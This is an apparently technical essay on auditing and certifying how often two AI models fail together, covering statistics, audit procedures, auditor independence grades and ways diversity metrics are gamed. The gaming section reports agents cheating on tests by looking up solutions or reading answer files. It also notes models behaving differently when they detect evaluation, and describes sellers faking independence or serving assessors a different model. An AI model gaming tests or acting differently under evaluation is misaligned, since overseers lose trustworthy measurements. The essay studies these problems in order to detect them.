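Engineers often estimate the beta factor from a system's design rather than from observed failures, because common-cause failures are too rare to count in most plants. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes methods for doing this with control systems in nuclear power plants. The methods score a system on features known to prevent common-cause failures and convert the scores into a beta factor. Someone assessing AI models this way would first need evidence that the chosen features predict shared failures. So far, differences in vendor or architecture have predicted them poorly.

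A beta factor calculated from pairs also doesn't determine how often all components fail together. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) compares repair policies under 31 models of failure that all have the same pairwise beta factor. In some of these models a shock destroys every component, while in others each component has some chance of surviving it.

The alpha-factor model is more detailed, giving the share of failure events in which exactly one component fails, exactly two fail, and so on (*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, 2013). At least one of A and B fails on 160 questions. Only one fails on 75% of these, and both fail on 25%. With five such models, all five would fail in 11% of failure events under the common-shock model but only 3.8% under the difficulty spread, so measuring these shares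 could distinguish the two. The shares are hard to estimate, though, because engineers usually have plenty of data on how often a component fails but very little on how many fail together.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

If a pair of models has a true joint failure rate of r, the chance of seeing no joint failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). This drops to 5% when rn is about 3. An assessor who sees no joint failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

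To show that two models' joint failure rate is below one in a million, an assessor needs three million trials without a joint failure. If one joint failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials. The pair's true rate has to be well below the target for it to have a good chance of passing. A pair with a true rate of one in a million would pass the three-million-trial test only 5% of the time, and a pair with a rate of one in ten million would pass 74% of the time.

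Small tests can set only weak upper limits on the failure rate. Chen's 130 science questions produced no complete failures, so the rule of three puts their rate below 2.3%. Chen reports 3% because the calculation uses a two-sided interval, which replaces the 3 in the rule with 3.7.

The trials must be separate cases drawn from the intended use. Rewording each of 1,000 questions 3,000 times produces three million answers, but if the models fail on a question however it is worded, the evidence is closer to that from 1,000 trials. The limit also applies only to the population the assessor sampled.

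### Testing B on A's known failures

The probability that models A and B both fail is p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B | A), so an assessor can concentrate on items that A is known to fail. If B gets all 300 such items right, the rule of three puts its failure rate on them below 1%. Those 300 questions are then enough to put the joint failure rate below one in a million if A fails on one item in 10,000.

This reduces the work of running and grading B, but it does not make A's failures easier to find. If A fails on one item in 10,000, finding 300 failures takes about three million items. The method is therefore most useful when records of A's use already contain many failures. The assessor also needs a reliable upper limit on A's failure rate, because an error in that limit causes a proportional error in the joint failure rate calculated from it.

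The test can quickly detect a bad pair. In the worked example, B fails on 40% of the cases where A fails, so it has only a 0.6% chance of getting ten of them right in a row.

Known failures are seldom a random sample of all failures, and this can bias the result in either direction. People notice some mistakes more easily than others, and B probably avoids the obvious ones more often. Suppose people notice 90% of A's failures, and B answers all of those cases correctly but fails on the 10% that nobody notices. A test on 300 known failures would put B's failure rate, given that A fails, below 1% when it is really 10%. The bias is worst if people found A's failures by comparing its answers with B's, because the sample then leaves out every case in which both gave the same wrong answer.

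A collection of failures on unusually hard items has the opposite bias, because B is likely to fail on those too. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that a joint failure on an easy task is better evidence of a shared blind spot than one on a hard task. Keeping only the failures that A repeats on every run also selects harder items, so B will look worse than it would in a system that runs each model once.

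The best remedy is to draw cases at random from real use and have people mark A's answers without seeing B's. If that is too expensive, the assessor can at least record how people found each failure and report B's results separately for each source.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

A pass-or-fail test can miss that a model that answered a query safely had a small chance of answering dangerously. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this chance, called the elicitation probability, for each query. It then uses the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values in a much larger deployment.

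The forecast relies on a regularity in extreme values. Suppose that only one query in n has an elicitation probability above p. As n grows, p rises, and −ln(p) tends to shrink by about the same factor for every tenfold increase in n. For example, if p is 0.01% for the top query in 100 and 0.1% for the top query in 1,000, −ln(p) falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.2 for the top query in 10,000, and once more gives 3.9 for the top query in 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten highest values in each test.

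The study mainly tested whether Claude models from 2024 would give harmful information about chemical and biological substances. When the method used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, it underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the values. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

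A factor of ten is a wide margin for a certificate. The forecast also relies on only ten values, so one odd query can change it. The method requires test queries from the same population as those in deployment, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model. The experiments covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test, so a forecast for billions of queries would extrapolate well beyond the evidence.

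Jones and colleagues forecast the behaviour of one model at a time. For a pair of models, A and B, an assessor could multiply their estimated failure probabilities on each query to get the chance that both fail, if the randomness in their answers is unrelated, and then fit the trend to the highest products. Good separate forecasts for A and B would not be enough, because the forecast for the pair depends on whether their worst queries coincide. If both have a 1% chance of failing on the same query, they fail together on it once in 10,000 attempts. If A has a 1% chance of failing on its worst query but B's chance on that query is one in a million, they fail together on it once in 100 million. An assessor would therefore have to check the pair's forecast against a larger set of queries before relying on it.

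## What a certificate of diversity can state and how to check it

An assessor can certify a diversity claim, which is a checkable statement about how often named models fail together on a stated population of items. No test of practical size could show that two models will never make a catastrophic mistake together.

### A claim about models A and B

The table fills in such a claim for the worked example, with invented details where the example has none.

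| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | A, version 3.1, and B, version 2.4, each through its developer's own service |
| Settings | High reasoning effort, no tools, system prompts on file, one run per question |
| Items | 1,000 four-option questions, drawn at random from 20,000 that represent the buyer's work |
| Failure | Any answer that differs from the key, including refusals and unreadable output |
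| Result | A and B each failed on 100 questions and failed together on 40 |
| Upper bound | The joint failure rate on these 20,000 questions is below 5.2%, with 95% confidence |
| Baselines | 10 shared failures expected from the error rates alone, 32.5 after allowing for difficulty |
| Date | Tested 1–4 December 2026 |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or earlier if a version, a setting or the buyer's mix of questions changes |

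The upper bound comes from the exact binomial method, also called the Clopper–Pearson method. If the true joint failure rate were 5.18%, a random sample of 1,000 questions would contain 40 or fewer joint failures only 5% of the time, and higher rates would make such a low count even rarer. The two-sided interval is 2.9% to 5.4%, but a buyer who only worries about too many joint failures needs only the one-sided upper bound of 5.18%.

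The earlier equivalence test showed that this result is not good enough for a buyer who requires a rate below 5%. If the true rate is 4%, the assessor would need about 2,800 questions to have an 80% chance of supporting the claim that it is below 5%.

A seller's assurance that "our two vendors are independent" is less specific than this. If it means that the two companies have different owners, it may be true but has no bearing on where the models fail. If it means that the models fail independently at their overall error rates, they should fail together on 1% of questions, which is well below the interval. The seller could reply that independent models would share 32.5 failures once we allow for difficulty, so "independent" means little without a baseline. The seller could also dismiss any bad result as coming from the wrong version or the wrong kind of question, because the assurance specifies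 neither.

For a cross-check, the claim should instead count the 24 questions on which A and B gave the same wrong answer, which gives an exact upper limit of 3.4%. If B approves or rejects A's work, the claim should also give the share of good work that B rejects, because B could avoid ever failing together with A by rejecting everything.

Separate limits for hard and easy questions make a claim useful to more buyers. In the earlier split, A and B shared 38 failures on the 200 hard questions and 2 on the 800 easy ones. To be 95% confident that both limits hold, the assessor can calculate each at 97.5% confidence, which gives 25.1% for hard questions and 0.9% for easy ones. A buyer can then work out the limit for a different workload, which would be 2.1% if one question in twenty were hard and 13% if half were. The assessor has to decide which questions are hard before seeing A's and B's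 answers.

### The audit, step by step

An audit of the claim has seven steps. For each step, the table shows what access the assessor needs and what a third party could recheck later.

| Step | Access needed | What a third party can recheck |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and the analysis | None to the models | Whether the report follows the dated plan |
| 2. Draw hidden items | Records of the buyer's work, and experts to check the answer key | The random draw and a sample of the key |
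| 3. Confirm which models the services run | Ordinary use of both services, ideally with a trusted copy or proof from the provider | The identity tests, while the versions remain available |
| 4. Run the test | Ordinary use, with the buyer's settings | The count of failures, and a rerun of some items |
| 5. Report under several baselines | The marks, and other models' answers to the same items | Every calculation |
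| 6. Add attack and lineage evidence | Ordinary use for attacks; weights or developers' records for lineage | A sample of the attacks, and the records |
| 7. Sign the report | None to the models | Who signed, who paid, and whether the file has changed |

The plan in the first step should set the number of items, because an assessor who checks the result after every hundred items and stops when it looks good will pass bad pairs more often than the stated 5%. The plan should also specify the baselines. Jo and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what a suitable baseline for free-form text would be, so a claim about written reports may have to give the raw joint failure rate without one.

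Outsiders cannot examine hidden items, which makes a test hard to recheck. Cryptographic hashes largely solve this problem. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different string. Before the test, the assessor gives an outside witness the hashes of the plan, the items and the key. The assessor releases the files once the claim has expired, and anyone can then check them against the hashes to confirm that they are the originals.

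A hash does not show whether a record is complete: a genuine, signed and unaltered record of a web page may cover only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that keeps verified records of 3,413 web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the page, and 74 of those readings had stopped exactly at the software's size limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to state for each important record whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what they left out. A log of 1,000 answers from A and B would need the same information, because the assessor might have asked 1,200 questions and dropped 200.

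Black-box identity tests can help with the third step, but stronger proof needs the provider's cooperation. One example is remote attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement of which code and configuration it is running. The configuration needs checking as well as the model's name. Ghanem and Al-Bander, for example, cite a package of safety rules that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded.

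When B reviews A's work instead of answering the same questions, the fourth step needs a different test. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a coincident-failure ratio for this case:

ratio = share of A's own flaws that B misses / share of independently planted flaws that B misses.

If model B misses 40% of the flaws in model A's code but 10% of the flaws that people planted, the ratio of the miss rates is 4. A ratio of 1 would mean that B is no worse at finding A's flaws than the planted ones. The planted flaws have to be about as hard to find as A's, or the ratio will partly measure the difference in difficulty.

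Lineage evidence in the sixth step should go beyond the names of the vendors. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may share:

- training data
- ancestry, such as the same base model or a common teacher
- training procedure and vendor
- tools, prompts and other surroundings
- method of checking, such as a learned model or a fixed program
- the standard they check against, such as a written specification.

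Choosing a different vendor deals with the third item and part of the second, but two vendors may still have trained on much the same public text. The last item is easy to overlook, because two models with nothing else in common will both approve a program that follows a mistaken specification.

Ghanem and Al-Bander require a named person with the authority to withhold the opinion at the final step. AI systems may gather evidence but may not issue the verdict.

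### Checklists in safety engineering

The safety standard IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), offers a checklist for estimating the beta factor. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) describes the checklist, in which an engineer answers 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, including physical separation, diversity, training and environmental testing. Each answer earns a score that also depends on whether diagnostic tests can detect dangerous failures, and formulas convert the total into a beta factor.

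The standard does not explain the basis for the scores, so Govardhan Rao and colleagues had no principled way to score the 33 questions they wanted to add. Their replacement method multiplies the checklist result by 10%, 20% or 30% for a strong, moderate or poor safety culture, so that one judgement can triple the final value.

The checklist is also narrower than its use in discussions of AI suggests. The IEC's current edition puts it in an "informative" annex, as guidance rather than a requirement, and limits it to hardware-related failures. A typical case, from the IEC's draft of the standard (1997), is a broken cooling fan that makes every channel of a system overheat. Two language models that have learned the same false claim fail together for a rather different reason, so the standard's range of beta factors is a weak benchmark for them. The draft also allows engineers to use another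 method if failure data give a more accurate beta factor.

Such data can change the estimates considerably. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They estimated beta factors of 11–20% for equipment such as valves and gas detectors, where an industry handbook had assumed 5–7%. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups while others had many, so even a good average could be wrong for a particular plant. Hauge and colleagues still provided checklists, but for adjusting the measured averages to local conditions.

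The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to consider how much diversity is enough when nuclear plants began replacing analogue controls with digital ones. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010) describes three acceptable strategies. Two systems can use different technologies, such as analogue and digital, different approaches within one technology, such as microprocessors and programmable logic chips, or different architectures, such as two makes of microprocessor. Each strategy also calls for other differences, such as separate design companies and different sensor signals.

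The report also gives a method for scoring designs on 25 criteria in seven groups. Experts ranked the criteria within each group, and the ranks set their weights. In a group of three, the best criterion gets 3/6, the next 2/6 and the last 1/6. Each group's weight depends on how often 15 existing or recommended designs used its criteria. Using different technologies adds 1.00 × 0.5 × 100 = 50 points. Buying fundamentally different equipment from different manufacturers adds 0.25 × 0.4 × 100 = 10. The 15 designs averaged 271 points, and new designs are compared with that average.

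This method assumes that designers use a kind of diversity more often because it works better. No failure data went into the weights, so a high score shows that a system resembles common practice, which may or may not prevent joint failures. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) warns reviewers that the method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the only basis for accepting a design. The NRC also holds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely joint failures are. Its reviewers look at what would happen to the plant if one occurred. A buyer of AI models could likewise benefit from assuming that A and B will both be wrong at some point and working out what would limit the damage.

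### What current schemes cover

No established scheme appears to certify how often two AI models fail together. The standard with the closest title is ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify an organisation's AI management system. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the standard regulates the impartiality of these bodies but does not address whether an auditor's AI shares components with the system it audits, or whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

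The laws Ghanem and Al-Bander review have similar gaps. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but defines independence only by the auditor's relationships and interests. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't require protection against tampering. Ghanem and Al-Bander studied auditor independence and did not try to catalogue certification schemes, so a small private scheme for model diversity could exist without appearing in their review.

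### Grading the audit itself

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading every audit from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. They use "substrate" to mean the components a system depends on, including its model family, training data, tools, safety filters and hosting.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Components shared with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | Same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
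| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Provider's logs, which the provider could rewrite |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Different family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records with an outside witness |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays | No shared learned component, and an independent data path | Records from attested hardware, which also guards against fabrication at the start |

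The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, because a failure on any one scale is enough to spoil the audit. A regulator's auditor who used the audited model to read its own reports would get grade 0. If either side withholds the lineage of its components, the component grade, and therefore the overall grade, can be at most 1. In an audit of A and B, the assessor should also apply the component scale to any AI grader.

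Taking the lowest grade discards information. It also treats a 2 on one scale as comparable with a 2 on another, which nobody has established. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, with the lowest as a summary.

They also calculate what share of missed faults different audits would find and report, using stated assumptions rather than measurements of real audits. In one example, an internal team's auditing agent comes from the same family as the agent it audits. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a common cause. The auditing agent then catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first agent missed. If the team reports 60% of what its agent catches, it reports 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed. Other plausible values for the common-cause share and the reporting rate give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

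With the same declared parameters, an outside firm using the audited model's family would report 8.9% of missed faults in the worst fault class. An internal team with completely different components and attested records would report 51.6%. The second figure assumes a beta factor of 0.05 for the highest component grade, from the IEC 61508 range. Using 0.46, the value assumed for models from different vendors, lowers it to 30.6%. The calculation gives a reason to consider the auditor's components as well as its employer, but the percentages should not be quoted as detection rates.

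### Component checklists or behavioural tests

A checklist and a test can give conflicting results for the same pair of models. If A and B come from different families and vendors and use different tools, they would get grade 2 on the component scale, even though they share four times as many failures as their error rates predict. Conversely, two models with a common ancestor may have diverged enough to fail on different items in the buyer's work.

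A behavioural test measures what the buyer cares about, so the number in the certificate should come from one. But the test covers only the items and conditions in the sample. A thousand exam questions would not reveal that both services depend on the same data centre, or that a poisoned document has entered both training sets. A list of shared components can point to such causes before they produce any failures. The NRC relies on design features partly because complex digital systems have too many possible failures to test fully.

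The cap for undisclosed lineage is one of the more useful parts of the checklist approach. Text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 nearly always gave the same wrong answer. Without disclosure, the cap would have limited them to grade 1, giving a buyer some warning even without a test. But it would give the same low grade to any pair with undisclosed lineage, including one whose models rarely fail together.

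The test should set the bound, and the checklist should be used to decide what else needs testing and when the claim should expire. A good checklist result should never be used to lower the measured joint failure rate, because nobody has shown how well lists of AI components predict shared failures. To test this, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting known faults in AI agents, having auditors with each component grade look for them, and checking whether higher grades go with fewer shared misses. They recommend including panels of at least three auditors, because pairwise results are not enough.

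### The risk of false confidence

The main objection to certifying diversity is that buyers may remember the certificate and forget its conditions. A manager who sees A and B labelled "certified diverse" may remove a human check, even though the claim allows both models to be wrong on up to one question in twenty. Careful procedure doesn't prevent this, and Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance".

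Defenders of certificates can reply that organisations already rely on unsupported claims of independence. The British government's risk-management toolkit for public-sector AI, published in September 2026, lists testing by people "independent from the AI project team" among its ways to reduce risk. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a team could record this step as done and lower its risk score even if the testers used the same model family as the system under test, and the record would not show this.

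This reply makes a more convincing case for writing claims down than for awarding a seal. Buyers can compare a written claim with their own work, and critics can try to refute it. A seal with no number would have the same faults as the seller's assurance about two vendors, with an assessor's reputation added to it. We don't know whether buyers would read the number and the expiry date, so the best precaution is to put both on the front of the certificate, in wording such as "A and B failed together on 40 of 1,000 questions; valid for these versions until 1 June 2027."

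## How diversity metrics are gamed and go out of date

Once buyers choose models by a certified diversity score, sellers have a reason to improve that score with the least effort, even if the models still fail together as often as before. An accurate score can also become outdated when the models or the buyer's tasks change.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens, and all four can affect measures of diversity.

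In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the best score also selects for luck. Suppose a seller has 27 versions of model B, each of which would share 40 of model A's 100 failures on average. If luck affects each version separately, the version that does best on a given test will share only about 30 of those failures, but about 40 out of 100 on new questions.

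In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a measure tracks the goal over its usual range but not at the extremes. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" and scored how rarely other models gave the same one-word answers. Phi-4, a small open-weight model, scored highest by a wide margin, and 32% of its answers were unique to it. But in a hand-checked sample of 22 of these unique answers, only 15 were valid. Most of the others did not belong to the requested category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Phi-4's high score therefore came partly from wrong answers.

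The causal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when someone changes the measure without changing whatever normally links it to the goal. Differences in training may cause models both to write differently and to make different mistakes. Telling a model to answer in short bullet points changes its writing, and therefore its text similarity to other models, but probably not its mistakes.

In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Similarly, if buyers reward low error correlation, a seller can make its model produce extra errors to lower the correlation.

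### A copy that looks diverse

Suppose A fails 100 of 1,000 questions. A seller copies A, makes the copy give a random wrong answer to 100 randomly chosen questions, and sells it as B. On average, A already fails ten of those questions, so B keeps all 100 of A's failures and adds 90 new ones.

| | A and an exact copy | A and the noisy copy | A and the original B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's failures | 100 | 190 | 100 |
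| Shared failures | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Error correlation | 1 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CAPA | 1 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Shared failures divided by the number expected under the product rule | 10 | 5.3 | 4 |

The noise makes the copy look more independent on all four measures in the lower rows. The copy disagrees with A three-quarters as often as the original B does, but it is never right when A is wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes cases where pushing a measure too far is useless from cases where it is harmful. It proves that harm is more likely when very large gaps between the measure and the goal are not too rare. Here the noise doesn't help someone who wants a backup for A, and it harms anyone who relies on B alone.

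A diversity claim should include an upper limit on the joint failure rate, because extra errors in either model can raise that rate but never lower it. Comparisons of correlation or disagreement should also hold each model's accuracy fixed, so that correlation can fall only if the models share fewer failures.

Holding accuracy fixed also means the seller must spoil many answers for the trick to work. If the seller spoils the copy's answers to a share n of the questions, the copy's correlation with A is √((1 − n) / (1 + 9n)). To match the original B's 0.33, the seller would have to spoil 44% of the answers, and the copy would then get half of the test wrong.

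Repeated runs can expose the noisy copy too, if its random errors fall on different questions each time. Two runs of the copy, with 190 failures each, would share about 109 of them, which gives a reliability of 0.47. If A always gives the same answers, dividing 0.69 by the square root of 0.47 gives a noise-corrected correlation of 1. A seller could defeat this check by making the copy give wrong answers to the same questions every time, but the joint failure rate would still be 10%.

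### Other ways to improve the number

There seems to be no published case of a seller gaming a diversity claim, which is unsurprising because no established scheme certifies such claims. The closest evidence comes from leaderboards and model resellers. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes widespread intentional misconduct as hard, if not impossible, to prove, so an assessor should look for signs that a result is misleading without waiting for proof of intent.

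A seller can lower the reported joint failure rate by choosing easy questions. On the 800 easy questions in the earlier example, A and B shared only two failures, a joint rate of 0.25% instead of 4%. A buyer could detect this by comparing each model's own failure rate, which was 2.5% on the test but is 10% on the buyer's work. The seller could also choose favourable settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites research showing that prompt format alone can change the same model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

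Choosing the baseline gives the seller even more freedom to change the result. The baselines applied earlier to A and B predicted from 10 to 62.5 shared failures, so a seller could report a shortfall of 22.5 instead of an excess of 30 without changing any of the models' answers. An assessor should be suspicious of a report with only one baseline, especially if that baseline was fitted mainly to the two models and their relatives.

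Developers have picked the best of many attempts on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Meta tested 27 private variants there in one month before the release of Llama 4. The Arena let some developers test variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. As in the regressional example, a seller who tested many versions of B and reported only the best result could show about 30 shared failures instead of 40. A second test on new questions would reveal the difference. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score and limit private variants, for example to three at a time. An assessor could similarly list every version tested.

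A seller who has seen the test could train B on the right answers to the 40 questions that both models failed. This would cut the measured joint failure rate to zero but raise B's accuracy only from 90% to 94%. The assessor would then certify a joint failure rate below 0.3%, although the rate in real use might still be about 4%. A sign of this training would be that B does much better on the test questions A failed than on new questions A gets wrong.

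Leaks have already damaged ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in February 2026, 18 months after releasing it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, treats this as part of a wider problem that includes test questions in training data and wrong answer keys. He wants every leaderboard to publish leak checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place.

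Training on similar questions can also raise a model's test score even if no test questions have leaked. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This would be a legitimate improvement if the buyer's work resembled the test, but otherwise it would be misleading.

Changing a model's writing style can change its text-similarity scores, although the known example was accidental. In a pilot study, Parikh used an embedding model to compare longer answers, and Ernie 4.5 appeared to be the clearest outlier because of its wordiness and formatting. When limited to one word, Ernie was more conventional than most models, and every answer it gave was also given by at least one other model. An assessor can check for this effect by fixing the length and format of the answers. Someone could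 also lower CKA without changing a model's answers, as described earlier.

A seller can also give the assessor a different model from the one customers use. Meta's entry on Chatbot Arena was an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, customised to appeal to human voters. Its answers were longer, more formatted and full of emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operator said Meta should have made the customisation clearer and promised to update its own policies. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

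Zhu and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise unusual test queries and send only those to the advertised model, though no case appears to have been documented. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) therefore requires audits to keep working when providers take countermeasures. The assessor can mix test questions with normal work, send them from ordinary customer accounts as well as its own, and compare the results. Models may also act differently when they detect a test, even if the provider is honest.

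Agents can hide their failures by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% when cheated passes were counted as failures. Strict warnings reduced cheating but did not stop it. If two agents look up the same solution, the test records two successes where there might have been a joint failure. The cheating is visible in the record of the agents' actions, so an assessor has to read the records of passes as well as failures.

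### Why an honest result goes out of date

Providers can update a model without telling anyone. The hourly checks described earlier found 0.86 suspected changes per service per year. If A and B each changed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one change during a six-month certificate would be about 58%. Nearly all the suspected changes affected open-weight models, so the risk for a pair of closed models may be much lower.

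*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out that a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several vendors' models, may send only part of its traffic to a substitute, whether through misconfiguration, cost-cutting or deception. Zhang and colleagues add that a service that passes an identity check may not pass it later. By the time they wrote, four of the 17 unofficial resellers they had identified had shut down.

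The two models may also grow more alike because one learns from the other's answers, or because both learn from the same third model. Tieman and Markou found that answers from 38 models by 20 providers differed little in meaning. They suspect the cause is similar data and methods, and possibly training on other models' outputs, but they did not test this. Parikh found that, in three open training pipelines, supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) moved models closer to other models' usual answers than any other single step did. One round of fine-tuning on A's answers could therefore change B considerably, though nobody has shown that their shared failures would increase as much.

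Test questions lose value with use. An assessor who tests model B through its developer's service gives the developer a copy of every question, even if the assessor keeps the answer key secret. Ghanem advises treating test sets as sensitive and rotating them.

The number of shared failures can change when the buyer's work changes, even if the models stay the same. In the earlier example, increasing the share of hard questions from 20% to 50% raised the number of shared failures from 40 to 96.

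No published study appears to have measured how quickly a pair's joint failure rate changes from one model version to the next. The closest evidence concerns writing and comes from *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026). In that study, 23 model versions from three vendors rewrote scientific abstracts, and programs were trained to detect the rewrites. For 18 of 20 later versions, programs trained only on the same vendor's earlier versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'.

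Parikh's results for one-word answers also differ between families. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers. Claude models did too until the fifth generation, which gave less conventional ones. Parikh found no overall trend after adjusting for each model's tier, such as small and fast or large and capable. Neither study measured shared errors, but if those change as unevenly as vocabulary does, one release could change them more than several others combined. An expiry date alone would then be poor protection against an outdated certificate.

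### When and how to retest

Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever either model, its vendor or its fine-tuning changes. A fuller list of triggers for a diversity claim would be:

- a provider announces a new version, or a change-detection test raises an alarm
- the buyer changes a prompt, tool or other setting
- the mix of questions in the buyer's work moves outside a range stated in the claim
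- the test questions may have leaked
- a developer reveals that it trained one model on the other's answers
- the claim reaches its expiry date.

If the test questions may have leaked, the assessor needs new ones. For other events that trigger a retest before the certificate expires, a short sequential test can show whether a full retest is urgent. The assessor asks one question at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to decide.

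Suppose the assessor wants to know whether A and B's joint failure rate has doubled from 4% to 8%. The standard method, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, compares how well the two rates explain the results so far. The assessor stops when one rate makes the results 19 times as likely as the other does, which keeps the chance of either kind of mistake at about 5%. In this case, the method reduces to a simple rule. After n questions, the assessor compares the number of joint failures with 0.058 × n:

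- If the number is at least 4 higher, the assessor raises an alarm.
- If it is at least 4 lower, the assessor stops and concludes that the rate has not doubled.
- Otherwise, the assessor asks another question.

After 100 questions, for example, ten joint failures would raise an alarm, and one would end the test without an alarm. The test takes about 180 questions on average if the joint failure rate has doubled to 8%, and a little over 200 if it is still 4%. A test with a fixed number of questions would need nearly 400 for the same error rates. The method sets its limits to allow for repeated checks, unlike an assessor who stops when a result looks good.

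If model A has not changed, the assessor can test model B on just a random sample of the questions A gets wrong. If B used to fail on 40% of these, a doubling of the joint failure rate would raise that to 80%, which takes only about ten questions to detect. This is a quick first check after an update to B, but it would miss an increase in A's own failures.

An alarm should lead to a full retest rather than immediate withdrawal of the certificate. The original 4% was only an estimate, and if the true rate had been 5.2% all along, the test would raise an alarm roughly a quarter of the time. Also, if each monthly test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

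Passing the short test should not extend the certificate's expiry date; only passing another full test should. The short test shows that the pair's joint failure rate has probably not doubled to 8%, which is much weaker than the original claim that it is below 5.2%.
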